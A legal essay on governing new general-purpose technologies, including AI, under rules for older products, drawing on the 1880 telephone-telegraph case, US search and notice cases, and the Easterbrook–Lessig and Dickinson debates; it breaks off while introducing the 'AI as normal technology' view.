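# Regulating General-Purpose Technologies as Faster Versions of Existing Products

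## How new technologies come under old rules

Most new technologies reach the market before anyone has written rules for them, so judges and regulators start from existing rules, often those for whatever product the new technology seems to improve on. They treat an online map as a map, or a trading algorithm as a fast trader. Old-product framing is the habit of governing a new technology by the rules of an existing product whose output it delivers faster or more cheaply. The habit matters most for technologies such as electricity and artificial intelligence, which are used in so many products that they only partly resemble any one old product, at best. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether the habit does harm. An 1880 English case about the telephone shows how an old rule can be applied to a new technology, and how much depends on the rule's wording.

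### The telephone case of 1880

The Post Office took over Britain's inland telegraph network in 1870. According to *Events in British Telecomms History*, the government paid nearly £6 million to the private companies and another £1.75 million to the railways. The Telegraph Act of 1869 gave the Postmaster-General, the minister in charge of the Post Office, the exclusive right to transmit telegrams.

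Telephones arrived in Britain in 1877. By the end of 1879 two companies, one using Alexander Graham Bell's patents and the other Thomas Edison's, had opened exchanges in London. The business was tiny. The first known British telephone directory, from January 1880, listed 250 subscribers, according to BT Heritage & Archives' *Private and municipal telephone companies* (2008). The two companies merged that May. The Post Office had a new and expensive network to protect, and it went to court, claiming that the Edison company's wires and apparatus were telegraphs.

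The dispute depended on how the law defined a telegraph. legalblog.ie's *Telephone Development* reproduces the definition in an Act of 1863, which covered wires used for telegraphic communication, their casing and any connected apparatus. The Act of 1869 added any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications "by means of electric signals", and it defined a telegram as a message sent by telegraph. The company replied that the Act could not apply to the telephone, which carried a human voice by a process nobody knew in 1869. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supported the company in an affidavit that the Edison Papers at Rutgers catalogue as *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*. He had written what he called an "exceedingly general" definition of the telegraph for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and he swore that even this definition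 was never meant to cover the Bell or Edison telephone.

The IET Archives' *The Attorney General v The Edison Telephone Company of London Ltd* names the judges as Baron Pollock and Mr Justice Stephen, who ruled for the Post Office on 20 December 1880. Stephen conceded that nobody in Parliament had been thinking of telephones, but he said Parliament had used "language embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity", as quoted in the case summary *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*. He also relied on the purpose of the 1863 Act, which let telegraph companies open streets, take land, hang wires over highways and fix posts to roofs. He thought it would be absurd if those powers depended on how the current conveyed the information. The court therefore held that a telephone was a telegraph and that a telephone conversation was a telegram.

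The court's reasoning is better than the result sounds, since laying a telephone wire requires the same digging in the street as laying a telegraph wire. But the Post Office went to court over its monopoly, and the reasons for letting companies lay wires don't justify letting only one body send messages along them. The blog post *classifying communications services* (2011) calls the decision "reasonable and well-argued" and blames the statute. It argues that nobody in 1869 knew of the telephone, so nothing about the telephone could have justified reserving it to the state.

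The companies lost the case but still held patents the Post Office needed, so the two sides compromised. The Post Office licensed the merged company for 31 years from 1 January 1881. Until August 1884, each licence covered only a circle of four or five miles around a town centre. The Post Office bought the long-distance lines in the 1890s. When the licences expired at the end of 1911, it took over the National Telephone Company, which had by then absorbed most of its rivals. From 1912 the Post Office was the monopoly supplier everywhere except Hull, Portsmouth and Guernsey. BT Heritage & Archives notes that British legislation did not distinguish the telephone from the telegraph until 1951.

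It is less clear whether the ruling held the telephone back. Historians have generally thought that the Post Office obstructed telephony to protect its telegraphs. Fava-Verde (2016), in *Private telegraphy*, argues instead that the Post Office sped up adoption by converting the switchboards and private wires it already rented to telegraph customers into telephone exchanges. In the United States, legal regulation reached the telephone market only in 1910, according to Black and Murray (2019) in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*. Yet daily calls per 1,000 people rose only from 4 to 37 during the eighteen years of Bell's patent monopoly, and then to 391 by 1910 once competitors could enter. Patents are thus a rival explanation for any slow start in Britain, where the master patents lasted until 1890 and 1891. The classification did plainly determine who could approve or refuse a telephone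 company.

### From definition to remedy

When a court or agency decides that a new technology fits the legal definition of an existing product, the duties and powers written for that product apply to the technology too. The existing product's regulator gains authority over the technology, and anyone it harms gets the remedies that the old law offers. Each step also carries over assumptions about the old product.

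Matching depends on which features of the old product a court considers essential. In 1880 the statute specified the means, electric signals, and the judges treated the difference between a coded message and a live conversation as irrelevant. The UK Supreme Court took a narrower approach in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (2023), which concerned whether digital editions of *The Times* and *The Sun* were "newspapers", on which Britain charged no value-added tax. A tribunal had found their content "fundamentally the same or very similar" to that of the print editions. The court accepted that statutes are in general "always speaking", meaning that judges read them in light of later inventions, even ones nobody could have foreseen. It still held that a newspaper, as people understood the word in 1975, was a printed object that a reader could use without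 a separate device, and that a digital edition was a different kind of product.

European tax law pushed the court towards that answer by freezing the list of exemptions and requiring a strict reading of them, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary statutes. Still, it shows how much room there can be for disagreement about whether a new product fits an old category, since an appeal tribunal had reached the opposite conclusion on the same facts. New legislation extended the exemption to digital editions from May 2020 anyway. Together, the two cases look almost perverse, because the telephone was placed in the old category for using the same medium, though it delivered something different, while the digital newspaper was left out even though it delivered much the same thing as print.

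The duties and powers that followed in 1880 suited the telephone unevenly. Those about wires fitted, for the reason Stephen gave, but those about secrecy assumed an official with a message in hand. An Act of 1868 had made it a crime for Post Office staff to disclose or intercept a message entrusted to the Post Office for transmission, which was sensible when a clerk had to read every message to send it. A century later, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), which concerned police telephone tapping, recorded that neither side disputed that the offences in the Telegraph Acts covered telephone calls. But in 1884, four years after the ruling, Parliament had created a further disclosure offence, and section 11 of the *Post Office (Protection) Act, 1884* defined a telegram for that purpose as "a written or printed message or communication". On its face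 this definition leaves out a spoken call, so a telephone conversation that counted as a telegram under one Act apparently did not count as one under the 1884 Act.

The 1869 Act also exempted lines between premises of the same owner from the monopoly, and in 1909 the House of Lords applied this exemption to telephones in *Postmaster General v National Telephone Co Ltd*. It covered a line between an owner's house and office, but not a line to someone else's premises. The exemption was useful for telegraphy because many firms rented private wires, but it was less useful for telephones, which people mostly want for reaching others.

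Under the 1869 Act, the Postmaster-General could grant or refuse a licence at his discretion, as a Treasury minister told the Commons in April 1888 (Hansard). That arrangement rested on the assumption that there would be one electrical network, run by the state. Once it covered the telephone, the state could decide who competed with its own service. Even towns that wanted to run their own exchanges, as Glasgow did, needed the Postmaster-General's licence.

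The remedies were built around an older risk, the dishonest clerk. The Telegraph Acts provided for the prosecution of an official who betrayed a message "contrary to his duty", but they gave much less protection to people whose calls the authorities themselves wanted to hear. The European Court of Human Rights found that, until 1937, the Post Office believed any telephone operator could lawfully intercept calls, and the police arranged interceptions directly with the head of the Post Office, without a minister's warrant. Opening a letter had long required such a warrant. In 1937, some sixty years after the first telephones, the government decided that the power to open letters also covered telephone calls, and so extended the warrant requirement to them. An official committee endorsed the analogy in 1957, arguing from letters to telegrams and from telegrams to telephones.

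In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) describes such misfits as over-inclusive or under-inclusive. She takes the textbook rule "no vehicles in the park" and supposes that its purpose is to keep out noise and pollution. The rule would be over-inclusive if it banned a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, and under-inclusive if it did not cover a noisy "hover car" that flies above the park. One classification can produce both faults, because a category brings in many rules with different purposes. The ruling that a telephone is a telegraph, for example, made sense for regulating street works but was at best arguable as a grant of monopoly.

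### Technology, product and output

Some inventions are harder to fit into existing categories than others. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it meets three conditions, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995: many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Goldfarb, in *Consumer Protection for General Purpose Technologies*, gives the steam engine, electrification and semiconductors as examples and expects artificial intelligence to be the next. The third condition matters most. Factories that install electric motors find new ways to arrange production, and their demand funds better motors, which make further rearrangements worthwhile. Goldfarb infers that early regulatory decisions about such a technology have an unusually large effect on the rate and direction of innovation, but admits that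 there is little research on which way the effect goes.

A rule can apply to a technology, the product somebody sells, or the output the user receives. In the case of electric lighting, the technology is electricity, the product is the lighting, and the output is light. A rule about how bright a workroom must be applies to the output, and a gas lamp can satisfy it as well as an electric one. A rule about how lamps are built applies to the product, and Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 was also named after the product. A rule about insulating the mains applies to the technology, and it is just as useful when the current drives a tram. An inspector who thought of electric lighting as a better gas lamp would check the brightness and the price and look for gas leaks. The gas rules would give no reason to look for a live wire, and they would not cover trams at all.

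Comparing a new product with an old one can still be right. Bennett Moses observes that the electric can opener saves time over the manual one and requires no change in the law. It runs on electricity, a general-purpose technology, but the product itself is just a faster can opener. The comparison causes problems when classifying one product replaces a decision about the technology behind it, or when the product does something its predecessor could not.

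### Kinds of rule

Legislators can tie a rule to a device, to a harm or function, or to a use. Technology-specific rules, which name a device or technique, are easy to apply but become outdated quickly. The US federal rule on what parties to a lawsuit must hand over originally listed documents, papers, books, accounts, letters, photographs and other tangible things. By 1970, its drafters thought they needed to add computer data.

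A technology-neutral rule targets a harm or a function, regardless of the technology involved. For example, a park that banned disturbing noise instead of vehicles would keep out a noisy hover car and admit a quiet bubble car. It might also have to cancel a political rally that its council may have wanted to allow. A use-based rule depends on what people use a system for, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, so the same software can be subject to strict requirements in a hospital and none in a video game.

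Real statutes mix these types. The Telegraph Act of 1869 was neutral among electrical devices, so it came to cover the telephone, but it was specific to electricity, so it did not cover a boy running across London with the same message. Its breadth brought new devices under the Act without settling whether it made sense to cover them. Bennett Moses doubts for a related reason that neutral drafting can be enough. A careful drafter can decide in advance whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but cannot do the same for something no one has yet imagined. On this account, how fairly the law treats new technologies depends less on its wording than on whether courts, agencies and law reform bodies keep revising it.

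Some argue that it is a mistake to regulate a general-purpose technology as a version of an existing product, which the legal scholar Yunsieg Kim calls the faster horse fallacy. Others argue that existing legal categories usually work, because courts can stretch them and legislatures can fill the gaps with tolerable drawbacks. A third view is that the law should stop classifying a technology's outputs and instead place duties on its developers and on inputs such as computing power.

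## The case that treating a technology as a faster product is a mistake

Yunsieg Kim, who teaches law at Hofstra University, made this argument in the *University of Illinois Law Review* in 2025. He defines the faster horse fallacy as mistaking a new technology for a cheaper, better version of an old one. Cars and horses can both carry people and cargo, but cars have features that horses lack, so they create problems that horses don't. A legislature that thought of cars as fast horses might fail to regulate petrol storage, even if it wrote good rules on stabling.

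Kim traces the error to a confusion between a product and its underlying technology. Companies usually sell the public products rather than technologies, and they design those products so that nobody has to understand how they work. Ford would have gone out of business if driving had required an engineering degree. People who find a product easy to use then think they understand the technology. Kim thinks lawyers have trouble avoiding this mistake because they have to know more about technology than the typical citizen but lack an engineer's training. As a result, he argues, the law is based on an inflated view of what technology can do and relies on it for tasks it cannot perform.

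His first example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side hands over relevant documents. Lawyers used to read through everything. With predictive coding, software learns from examples that lawyers have labelled, then sorts the documents by whether they are relevant or privileged. This is generally thought to be faster, cheaper and more accurate than human review. Kim objects that scholars treat it as the same activity at a lower price, and he says this distorts the outcomes of lawsuits. It could do so because a mistake in the labelled examples can affect the whole collection, whereas a lawyer who misreads a document gets only that one wrong. The side labelling the examples may also want to withhold documents, and a judge who thinks of the software as a faster human reviewer may never ask who trained it.

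Kim also says that regulators present electric vehicles as cleaner and cheaper petrol cars, which exposes motorists to new safety risks. For example, a damaged battery can catch fire again long after firefighters have put it out. This example is rather weak evidence of a general blind spot, since Congress noticed at least one new feature early. In 2010 it passed a law to make very quiet cars emit a sound that pedestrians can hear.

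### Email as a faster letter

Kim's remaining example, legal notice by email, is easier to test because judges have published their reasons for allowing or refusing it. A defendant who never hears of a lawsuit can lose by default, so the US Constitution requires plaintiffs to give notice. Under *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), the notice must be "reasonably calculated" to reach the people concerned. Kim argues that courts see email as a faster and cheaper equivalent of mail, and that this undermines the right to notice.

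He is right that the two differ. A postal worker delivers more or less whatever has an address and a stamp. An email has to get past a filter that estimates whether the recipient would want it, and Slawson (2024) puts spam at more than half of all email traffic. In a brief to a federal appeals court, the think tank TechFreedom (2025) describes the filters as "dynamic, probabilistic" systems. The brief opposes the Republican National Committee's attempt to subject spam filtering to common-carrier rules, the old duty of businesses such as railways to carry everyone's goods on equal terms. It is advocacy, but its point that those rules are older than spam and don't account for it is hard to dispute. An emailed summons from a stranger, with an attachment and a demand for a prompt reply, looks a lot like the messages that filters are built to catch. If a filter catches it, the sender usually gets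 no notice, whereas an undeliverable letter often comes back.

It is less clear that courts have overlooked any of this. The federal rule on serving defendants abroad, as reproduced in Judicature's *E-Service Across Borders*, lets a judge order service by any "other means" that no international agreement prohibits. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved email service under that rule in *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002). It also warned that senders usually cannot confirm that an email arrived and that attachments can cause problems. It left trial judges to weigh those limits case by case.

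A more recent case is mixed evidence for Kim. Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Holds That the Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service* describes a suit by the South Korean company that owns the trademarks for the song "Baby Shark" against dozens of sellers in mainland China. The trial court allowed service by email and, when nobody answered, issued an injunction against all of them. Kim's worry applies here, since the sellers could have been ignoring the case or could never have seen the message. The trial court later decided that the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, ruled out email for defendants in mainland China whose addresses the company knew. The Second Circuit agreed in December 2025. China has objected to service through "postal channels", so the objection covers email if it is a postal channel, and the treaty does not provide for email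 if it is not. The appeals court therefore did not have to decide whether email is a kind of mail. It accepted that email was quicker and cheaper, but said that this could not override the treaty.

The company could not find addresses for another 49 defendants, so the comparison with mail hardly mattered for them. The trial court held that the treaty did not apply to these sellers and granted a default judgment.

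In class actions, courts may be making the opposite mistake. A review on the legal site Jotwell of Christine Bartholomew's research on class notice says that due process locks in a preference for mailed notice, which was state of the art in 1950. Courts that insist on letters because the Supreme Court once endorsed them are also judging a new technology by an old product, but they trust email too little. On balance, the evidence on email supports Kim's claim about the technology better than his claim about judges. But a few appellate rulings cannot show how busy trial judges handle routine, unopposed requests, where an unexamined assumption would do most of its harm.

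### When a task becomes cheap

A technology can also cause trouble by doing exactly what people did before, for much less money. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) challenges the view that law is the main protector of privacy. He argues that society also relies on markets, norms, and physical or technological barriers, and he calls these barriers structural constraints. Some are explicit, such as a fence. Others are latent, meaning that they protect people even though nobody built them for that purpose. A court file that anyone may read, for example, stays fairly private as long as reading it requires a trip to the courthouse. Legislators seldom ban what is already too much trouble to do, so a technology that makes it easy can remove the protection with no change in the law.

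Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated one such barrier, the cost of following a car covertly, in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* in 2014. They found that a team of five officers costs police about $275 an hour, while a GPS device left on the car for 28 days, the period at issue in *United States v. Jones* (2012), costs about 36 cents an hour. Over those 28 days (672 hours), the team costs $184,800 and the device about $242, which makes the device roughly 760 times cheaper. With $1 million, a police force could follow five cars for 28 days using teams, or about 4,100 using GPS.

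Following a car with a team costs police $184,800, so they have to save this kind of surveillance for serious cases. With a GPS device it costs $242, and they can follow people on a hunch. Someone comparing only the outputs would see little to worry about, because the device records journeys on public roads that a team could also have watched. But the cost of a team meant that a rule letting police follow anyone on a public road let them follow only a few people in practice, and GPS removed that limit while the rule stayed the same.

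Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that a surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance by a factor of ten or more. The number is arbitrary, and a fall in cost isn't enough to show that a technique violates that expectation. Cheaper tracking also helps police find kidnappers, and high costs once prevented some surveillance that was worth doing. Still, the figures show a gap in Kim's definition. He describes the fallacy as seeing a new technology as merely cheaper and better, which suggests that the danger lies in features the old product lacked. But sometimes a new technology is merely cheaper, and its low price makes the old rule unsafe.

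### DNA swabs and smartphones

In two rulings a year apart, the US Supreme Court accepted one comparison with an older practice and rejected another. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), police had arrested Alonzo King for assault and swabbed the inside of his cheek, as Maryland law allowed. His DNA matched evidence from an unsolved rape, and a court convicted him of it. The Supreme Court upheld the swab by five votes to four, as a booking procedure much like fingerprinting. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) cites the ruling as an example of a court dismissing concerns about a technology because it was the "21st-century equivalent" of an older one.

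The majority said that DNA differed from fingerprint databases only in its greater accuracy, which is almost exactly the reasoning Kim warns about. Unlike a fingerprint, a DNA sample can reveal a person's relatives and inherited diseases. The majority did consider this, noting that the profile in the police database came from parts of the genome not thought to reveal such traits, and that Maryland law prohibited other tests. The comparison with a fingerprint is therefore fairly good for the profile but worse for the swab itself, because only a statute prevents the state from learning more from it.

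Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent made a different objection to the comparison. The majority said that the swab was meant to identify the person in custody, as fingerprints do. Scalia replied that the police already knew who King was and that the results took months to arrive. He said the real purpose was to look for evidence of other crimes.

In *Riley v. California* (2014), police had arrested David Riley and searched his smartphone without a warrant. Officers may generally search whatever an arrested person is carrying without one, and in 1973 the Supreme Court had allowed them to open a cigarette packet. The government argued that searching a phone was no different. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that one might as well treat a ride on horseback and a flight to the moon as the same thing because both take people from one place to another. A phone can hold years of messages, photographs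 and browsing records, which nobody could carry in a pocket on paper. Before phones, the size of a pocket limited these searches, an example of what Surden calls a latent constraint.

Roberts then returned to the reasons for the old rule, which lets police search people on arrest to find weapons and to stop them from destroying evidence. Data can't injure an officer, and police who have seized a phone can usually keep its owner from erasing it. The court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone's data. No new law was necessary, because the existing warrant requirement applied once the court rejected the comparison with a pocket. *Riley* was an easier case than *King* in this respect, since nobody seriously disputed the old rule's purpose.

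### How a poor comparison lasts

Sometimes the comparison is poor from the start, and the law then makes it hard to abandon. Crootof and Ard give the example of submarines, which naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 subjected to the rules for surface warships. Under those rules, a warship had to ensure the safety of an enemy merchant vessel's passengers and crew before sinking it. But a submarine has no room for extra passengers and cannot safely escort a captured ship into port. Navies widely ignored the rule during the Second World War, yet it still binds the states that agreed to it, and they have to rely on strained legal arguments to justify what they do.

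The submarine case shows how long an unsuitable rule can last, but it is doubtful evidence that diplomats misunderstood submarines. By 1930 every naval power had seen German submarines sink merchant ships in the First World War. The diplomats who applied the surface rule to submarines may have known that submarines could not easily comply, and may have wanted to stop them from attacking merchant ships at all.

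Bad comparisons can also lead courts to prohibit too much. US courts have held senders of spam liable under "trespass to chattels", an old tort that protects movable property from interference. Crootof and Ard point out that courts then extended the doctrine to useful web crawlers and non-commercial email.

Crootof and Ard offer two reasons why such classifications persist. People value stable law even when the rule is mediocre, and the classification influences how the technology develops. Companies are likely to build products that do well under whatever rule applies, which makes the rule look more natural than it did at first. The danger is greatest before people have settled on how to use a technology. Crootof and Ard describe household appliances that the manufacturer can switch off remotely. If switching one off hurts somebody, a court could compare the manufacturer to a repossession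 agent, a public utility or a landlord, each of which owes different duties. The first few rulings could affect what everybody later expects of such companies.

A third reason can be political. A small group that profits from a rule will usually organise to defend it, while a large public whose members each lose a little usually won't. Mistakes that favour a concentrated industry are therefore more likely to last than mistakes that hurt one. The Post Office, for example, had little reason to complain while British law kept treating telephones as telegraphs.

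### Why officials reach for the old frame

According to Crootof and Ard, lawyers and officials overwhelmingly prefer to stretch existing law rather than write new law. This is partly because lawyers spend years learning to match new facts to old cases. Reasoning by analogy also takes little effort, and it lets people who disagree about a law's purpose agree on a result.

Jurisdiction is another reason. Judges have to decide cases under existing law, and an agency has only the powers a legislature has given it. An agency that wants to act on a new technology therefore has to classify it as something the agency already regulates. If it says the technology is truly new, it may have to wait for the legislature to act, which could take years. Officials in this position may classify a new technology as an old one even though they know how the two differ.

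Businesses, both established and new, also argue for the comparisons that suit them. Aereo rented small antennas to subscribers and sent them broadcast television over the internet. Its lawyers compared the service to a home antenna with a digital recorder, which earlier cases had found lawful. In *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court likened it to cable television instead and ruled for the broadcasters. The dissenting justices thought it resembled a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. A ride-hailing company's lawyer also chooses a favorable comparison when insisting that the client is just a "data company".

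These motives complicate Kim's diagnosis. Teaching lawyers some engineering should help if officials misclassify technologies because they don't understand them, but it would help much less if officials choose the old category because it gives them jurisdiction or because an industry has lobbied for it. In 1880, for example, the Post Office had reason to want telephones under its monopoly even if it understood them.

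Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the choice of comparison matters well before a case reaches court. His review *AI is Like…*, published by the institute, lists 55 comparisons for artificial intelligence, from a brain to a weapon to electricity. He argues that metaphors influence what people invent, how scholars study it, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame the options, and finally how legislators and judges treat the technology. Metaphors can hinder, but they can also help. In the early 2000s, describing the electric car as a "computer on wheels" reportedly kept engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. That comparison drew attention to what was new about the electric car, unlike the one Kim criticises.

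Metaphors can also determine who is responsible for responding to a technology. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* recounts Maas's argument that the US military's early talk of "cyberspace" presented the internet as another domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. This helped justify a military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. Maas has a similar concern about calling AI systems "products". The word suggests that product safety law will be enough, but that law may miss risks that arise during development and damage to fundamental rights that people wouldn't naturally call a consumer injury.

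Maas cites a 2011 study in which metaphors had a real but limited effect on people's policy preferences. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned more towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures resembling public health. But most of the "virus" group still preferred law and order, though by a smaller majority. The effect may be smaller still for officials who have months to study a question and opponents eager to correct them.

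### Which omissions matter

Every comparison leaves something out, so showing that an official overlooked a feature of a new technology does not prove that the official made a mistake. If it did, no old rule could apply to a new technology. Kim's definition, taken literally, is open to this objection because any two technologies differ in some feature. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, argued as early as 1996 that new technologies rarely need specialised bodies of law.

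Crootof and Ard agree that all analogies are incomplete, but they think some omissions matter more than others. They ask lawyers to identify a technology's "legally salient characteristics", the traits relevant to the rule in question. Wagons and cars both have four wheels, which might matter under a law on axles but is irrelevant to a speed limit.

One of their examples is close to Kim's horse. In *United States v. One Automobile* (1916), a federal court in Montana decided that cars were not covered by a statute that let the government seize wagons used to carry liquor into areas where it was banned. If the statute's purpose was to keep liquor out, then for this statute a car was a faster wagon, and the differences between them gave the smuggler an undeserved escape. A reader who cares about the exact wording may still approve of the decision.

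A better test than counting differences is to ask what an old rule assumes about the old product and whether that assumption still holds. The rule on notice by post assumes that a correctly addressed message will probably reach the person, and spam filters make that less certain for email. The rule that let police follow cars on public roads assumed that they had the resources to follow only a few. No comparable assumption fails when people carry liquor in a car instead of a wagon.

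The test leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Crootof and Ard accept that choosing the relevant traits is partly subjective because it depends on how one reads the rule's purpose, and the justices in *King* disagreed about how to read it. The choice also depends on facts that may not exist yet. A court that compared email to post before spam became common might have been right at the time and wrong a few years later. Crootof and Ard therefore want officials to state the limits of their comparisons and re-examine them regularly. That is good advice, but the officials best placed to follow it often owe their authority to the original comparison.

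## The case that existing legal categories are enough

A person can agree with Kim that a car is not a fast horse and still doubt that cars need much law of their own. A driver who runs somebody over has usually been careless, and courts were dealing with carelessness long before there were cars. Most defenders of existing law rely on general rules about negligence, fraud, contract and property. A court can ask whether a driver took reasonable care without deciding whether a car is a kind of horse, so their position is harder to attack than old-product framing.

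### The law of the horse

Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, told a University of Chicago conference on internet law that the field made about as much sense as a "law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, but a student who read every kicking case would learn little about torts, the law of civil wrongs. Easterbrook thought even a future horse trader should study property, torts and commercial law, with horses as one example among many.

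He advised developing a sound law of intellectual property and then applying it to computer networks. He said he knew little about the technology and expected what he did know to be out of date within five years. Lawyers had not yet settled when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, so he thought they had little chance of writing good rules for something that changed much faster. He accepted that computers, by making copying cheaper, might tempt more people to break the law, and that this could justify more prosecutions. But he held that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance".

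That last claim is hard to reconcile with GPS tracking, where a fall in cost was enough to make the old rule unsafe. Copyright law already prohibited most commercial copying, so when copying became cheap the government could enforce the same prohibition more strictly. Police, however, had been allowed to follow cars on public roads, so there was no prohibition to enforce when tracking became cheap. Easterbrook's claim therefore works for conduct the law already forbids, but much less well for conduct it permitted because hardly anyone could afford it.

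Easterbrook also wanted more new law than his title suggests. In 1996 anybody could claim an unused internet address, and pranksters had put satirical pages at clinton96.org and dole96.org. He proposed property rights in these addresses, perhaps sold at auction, along with clearer copyright rules. If lawmakers gave a right to the wrong person, somebody who valued it more could buy it. This approach is sensible for internet addresses, because buyers and sellers can find each other, but it offers little to a pedestrian, who cannot negotiate with every passing driver.

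Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that the internet did have something general to teach lawyers. He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices, and what he called architecture, the way the physical world is built. On the internet, the architecture is code, meaning the software and hardware that determine what users can do. A child can't easily hide their age from a shopkeeper selling pornography, but a website in 1999 had no easy way to tell how old a customer was. The same ban on sales to children could thus work tolerably well in shops and badly online. Shoppers would also notice an employee who followed them around writing down what they looked at, and could decide to leave, but they don't notice when a website tracks them.

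Lessig thought governments could make the internet easier to regulate by influencing how people build it, because programmers can change its code. On this view, governments can also restore the structural constraints that Surden describes.

Lessig answers Easterbrook well on what is worth studying. He also shows that identically worded rules can have very different effects in two places. He does not show that legislatures should write special laws for the internet, and the introduction to the published version of *The Law of the Horse* limits his claim to cyberspace and disclaims any defence of other specialised subjects. One of his own examples supports Easterbrook. Checking ages online was so costly that the Supreme Court held in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) that Congress could not constitutionally require it. Congress had made the kind of legislative error Easterbrook predicted.

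The two men agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Easterbrook proposed a form of regulation by code, in which every file would carry its own terms for copying and payment, and software would read and apply them automatically. This would make bargains easier to strike, but whoever wrote the software could also block copying that the law allows.

### Dickinson's case for doing less

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, extends Easterbrook's argument to artificial intelligence in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that lawmakers cannot forecast technology, that early statutes favour large companies and give officials room for bias, and that courts can adapt general rules case by case in the meantime.

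Dickinson takes his argument about forecasting from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge a central planner needs is scattered among millions of people, many of whom could not put it into words. To write ideal rules for self-driving cars, a legislator would have to understand the sensors and know each town's roads, weather and tolerance for risk. Dickinson notes that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful after at least a century of research, so he sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI now.

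This argument proves less than he wants, because a legislature only needs a rule that is better than none, not the best possible one. Governments banned drunk driving, for example, without first settling whether moderate drinking is good for the heart.

Dickinson's evidence on who benefits from early statutes is better. Large companies have more reason than ordinary voters to lobby over the details of a new law, just as they do to defend an old one. In 2018, California's legislature rushed through a privacy act, written partly in language from industry lobbyists, to head off a stricter ballot measure. The state's assessment predicted that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the costs. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Dickinson acknowledges that the California act, his main example, also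 gave users meaningful new rights.

The risk of bias comes from limited budgets. No agency can pursue every violation, so its staff have to choose which ones to pursue, and they may choose according to politics or publicity. A broad statute gives them more people to choose from. Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with hackers in mind and in 1996 extended to almost any computer connected to the internet. The act prohibits anyone from exceeding "authorized access". Prosecutors and employers could read this to cover a worker who broke company policy by checking personal email. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

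The act is a good example of a statute that aged badly, but it is an awkward one for Dickinson because he recommends broad standards that judges can fill in over time. "Authorized access" was vague enough that judges had to fill it in, and lower courts disagreed about its meaning for decades, which left office workers unsure what was a federal crime.

Dickinson's history of the elevator is also less favourable to courts than he intends. Judges applied the ordinary law of negligence to elevators, while legislatures added detailed rules about ropes, brakes and operators. Some of these rules seem arbitrary, such as a 1901 Minnesota law that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But other statutes required automatic doors, which might have prevented the accident in *Donnelly v. Jenkins* (1880), a case Dickinson cites as a sign of public fear. A man who had fallen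 down an open elevator shaft lost that case because no evidence showed how the door had come to be open.

### Defamation by a language model

Defamation is Dickinson's best example of courts adapting an old rule. Language models sometimes produce false accusations against real people. ChatGPT's output described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery. The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its Llama model had falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol.

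Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that defamation law can deal with a statement nobody wrote because it never required a human author. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement about the plaintiff and was at fault, which today usually means at least negligent. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone directory printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Presumably nobody meant to insult the shop, but a careless printing error could still be libel.

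Dickinson identifies two ways a model's developer could be liable, neither of which requires a new statute or a theory of what a language model is. The developer could be liable for defective design if a better design was available at the time. Even if no better design was available, the developer could be liable if it learned that the model was producing a particular falsehood, had an opportunity to correct it, and kept publishing it.

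This convincingly explains how the old rule applies, but it is less clear how well the rule will work. A model that gave no answers about living people would defame nobody but would be much less useful, so a court has to decide how much usefulness a developer should give up for accuracy. Dickinson thinks legislators know too little to make that kind of trade-off, and a judge hearing one dispute may not know more. Notice also works differently for a chatbot. A newspaper can withdraw an article, but a model generates new text for each user, so the developer may have to block all answers about the person, including true ones and perhaps some about other people with the same name. And someone who loses a job because of a chatbot's answer to an employer may never learn the reason.

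### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a similar preference for existing institutions, which they base on a theory of how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They do not mean that AI is minor, and they stress in their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

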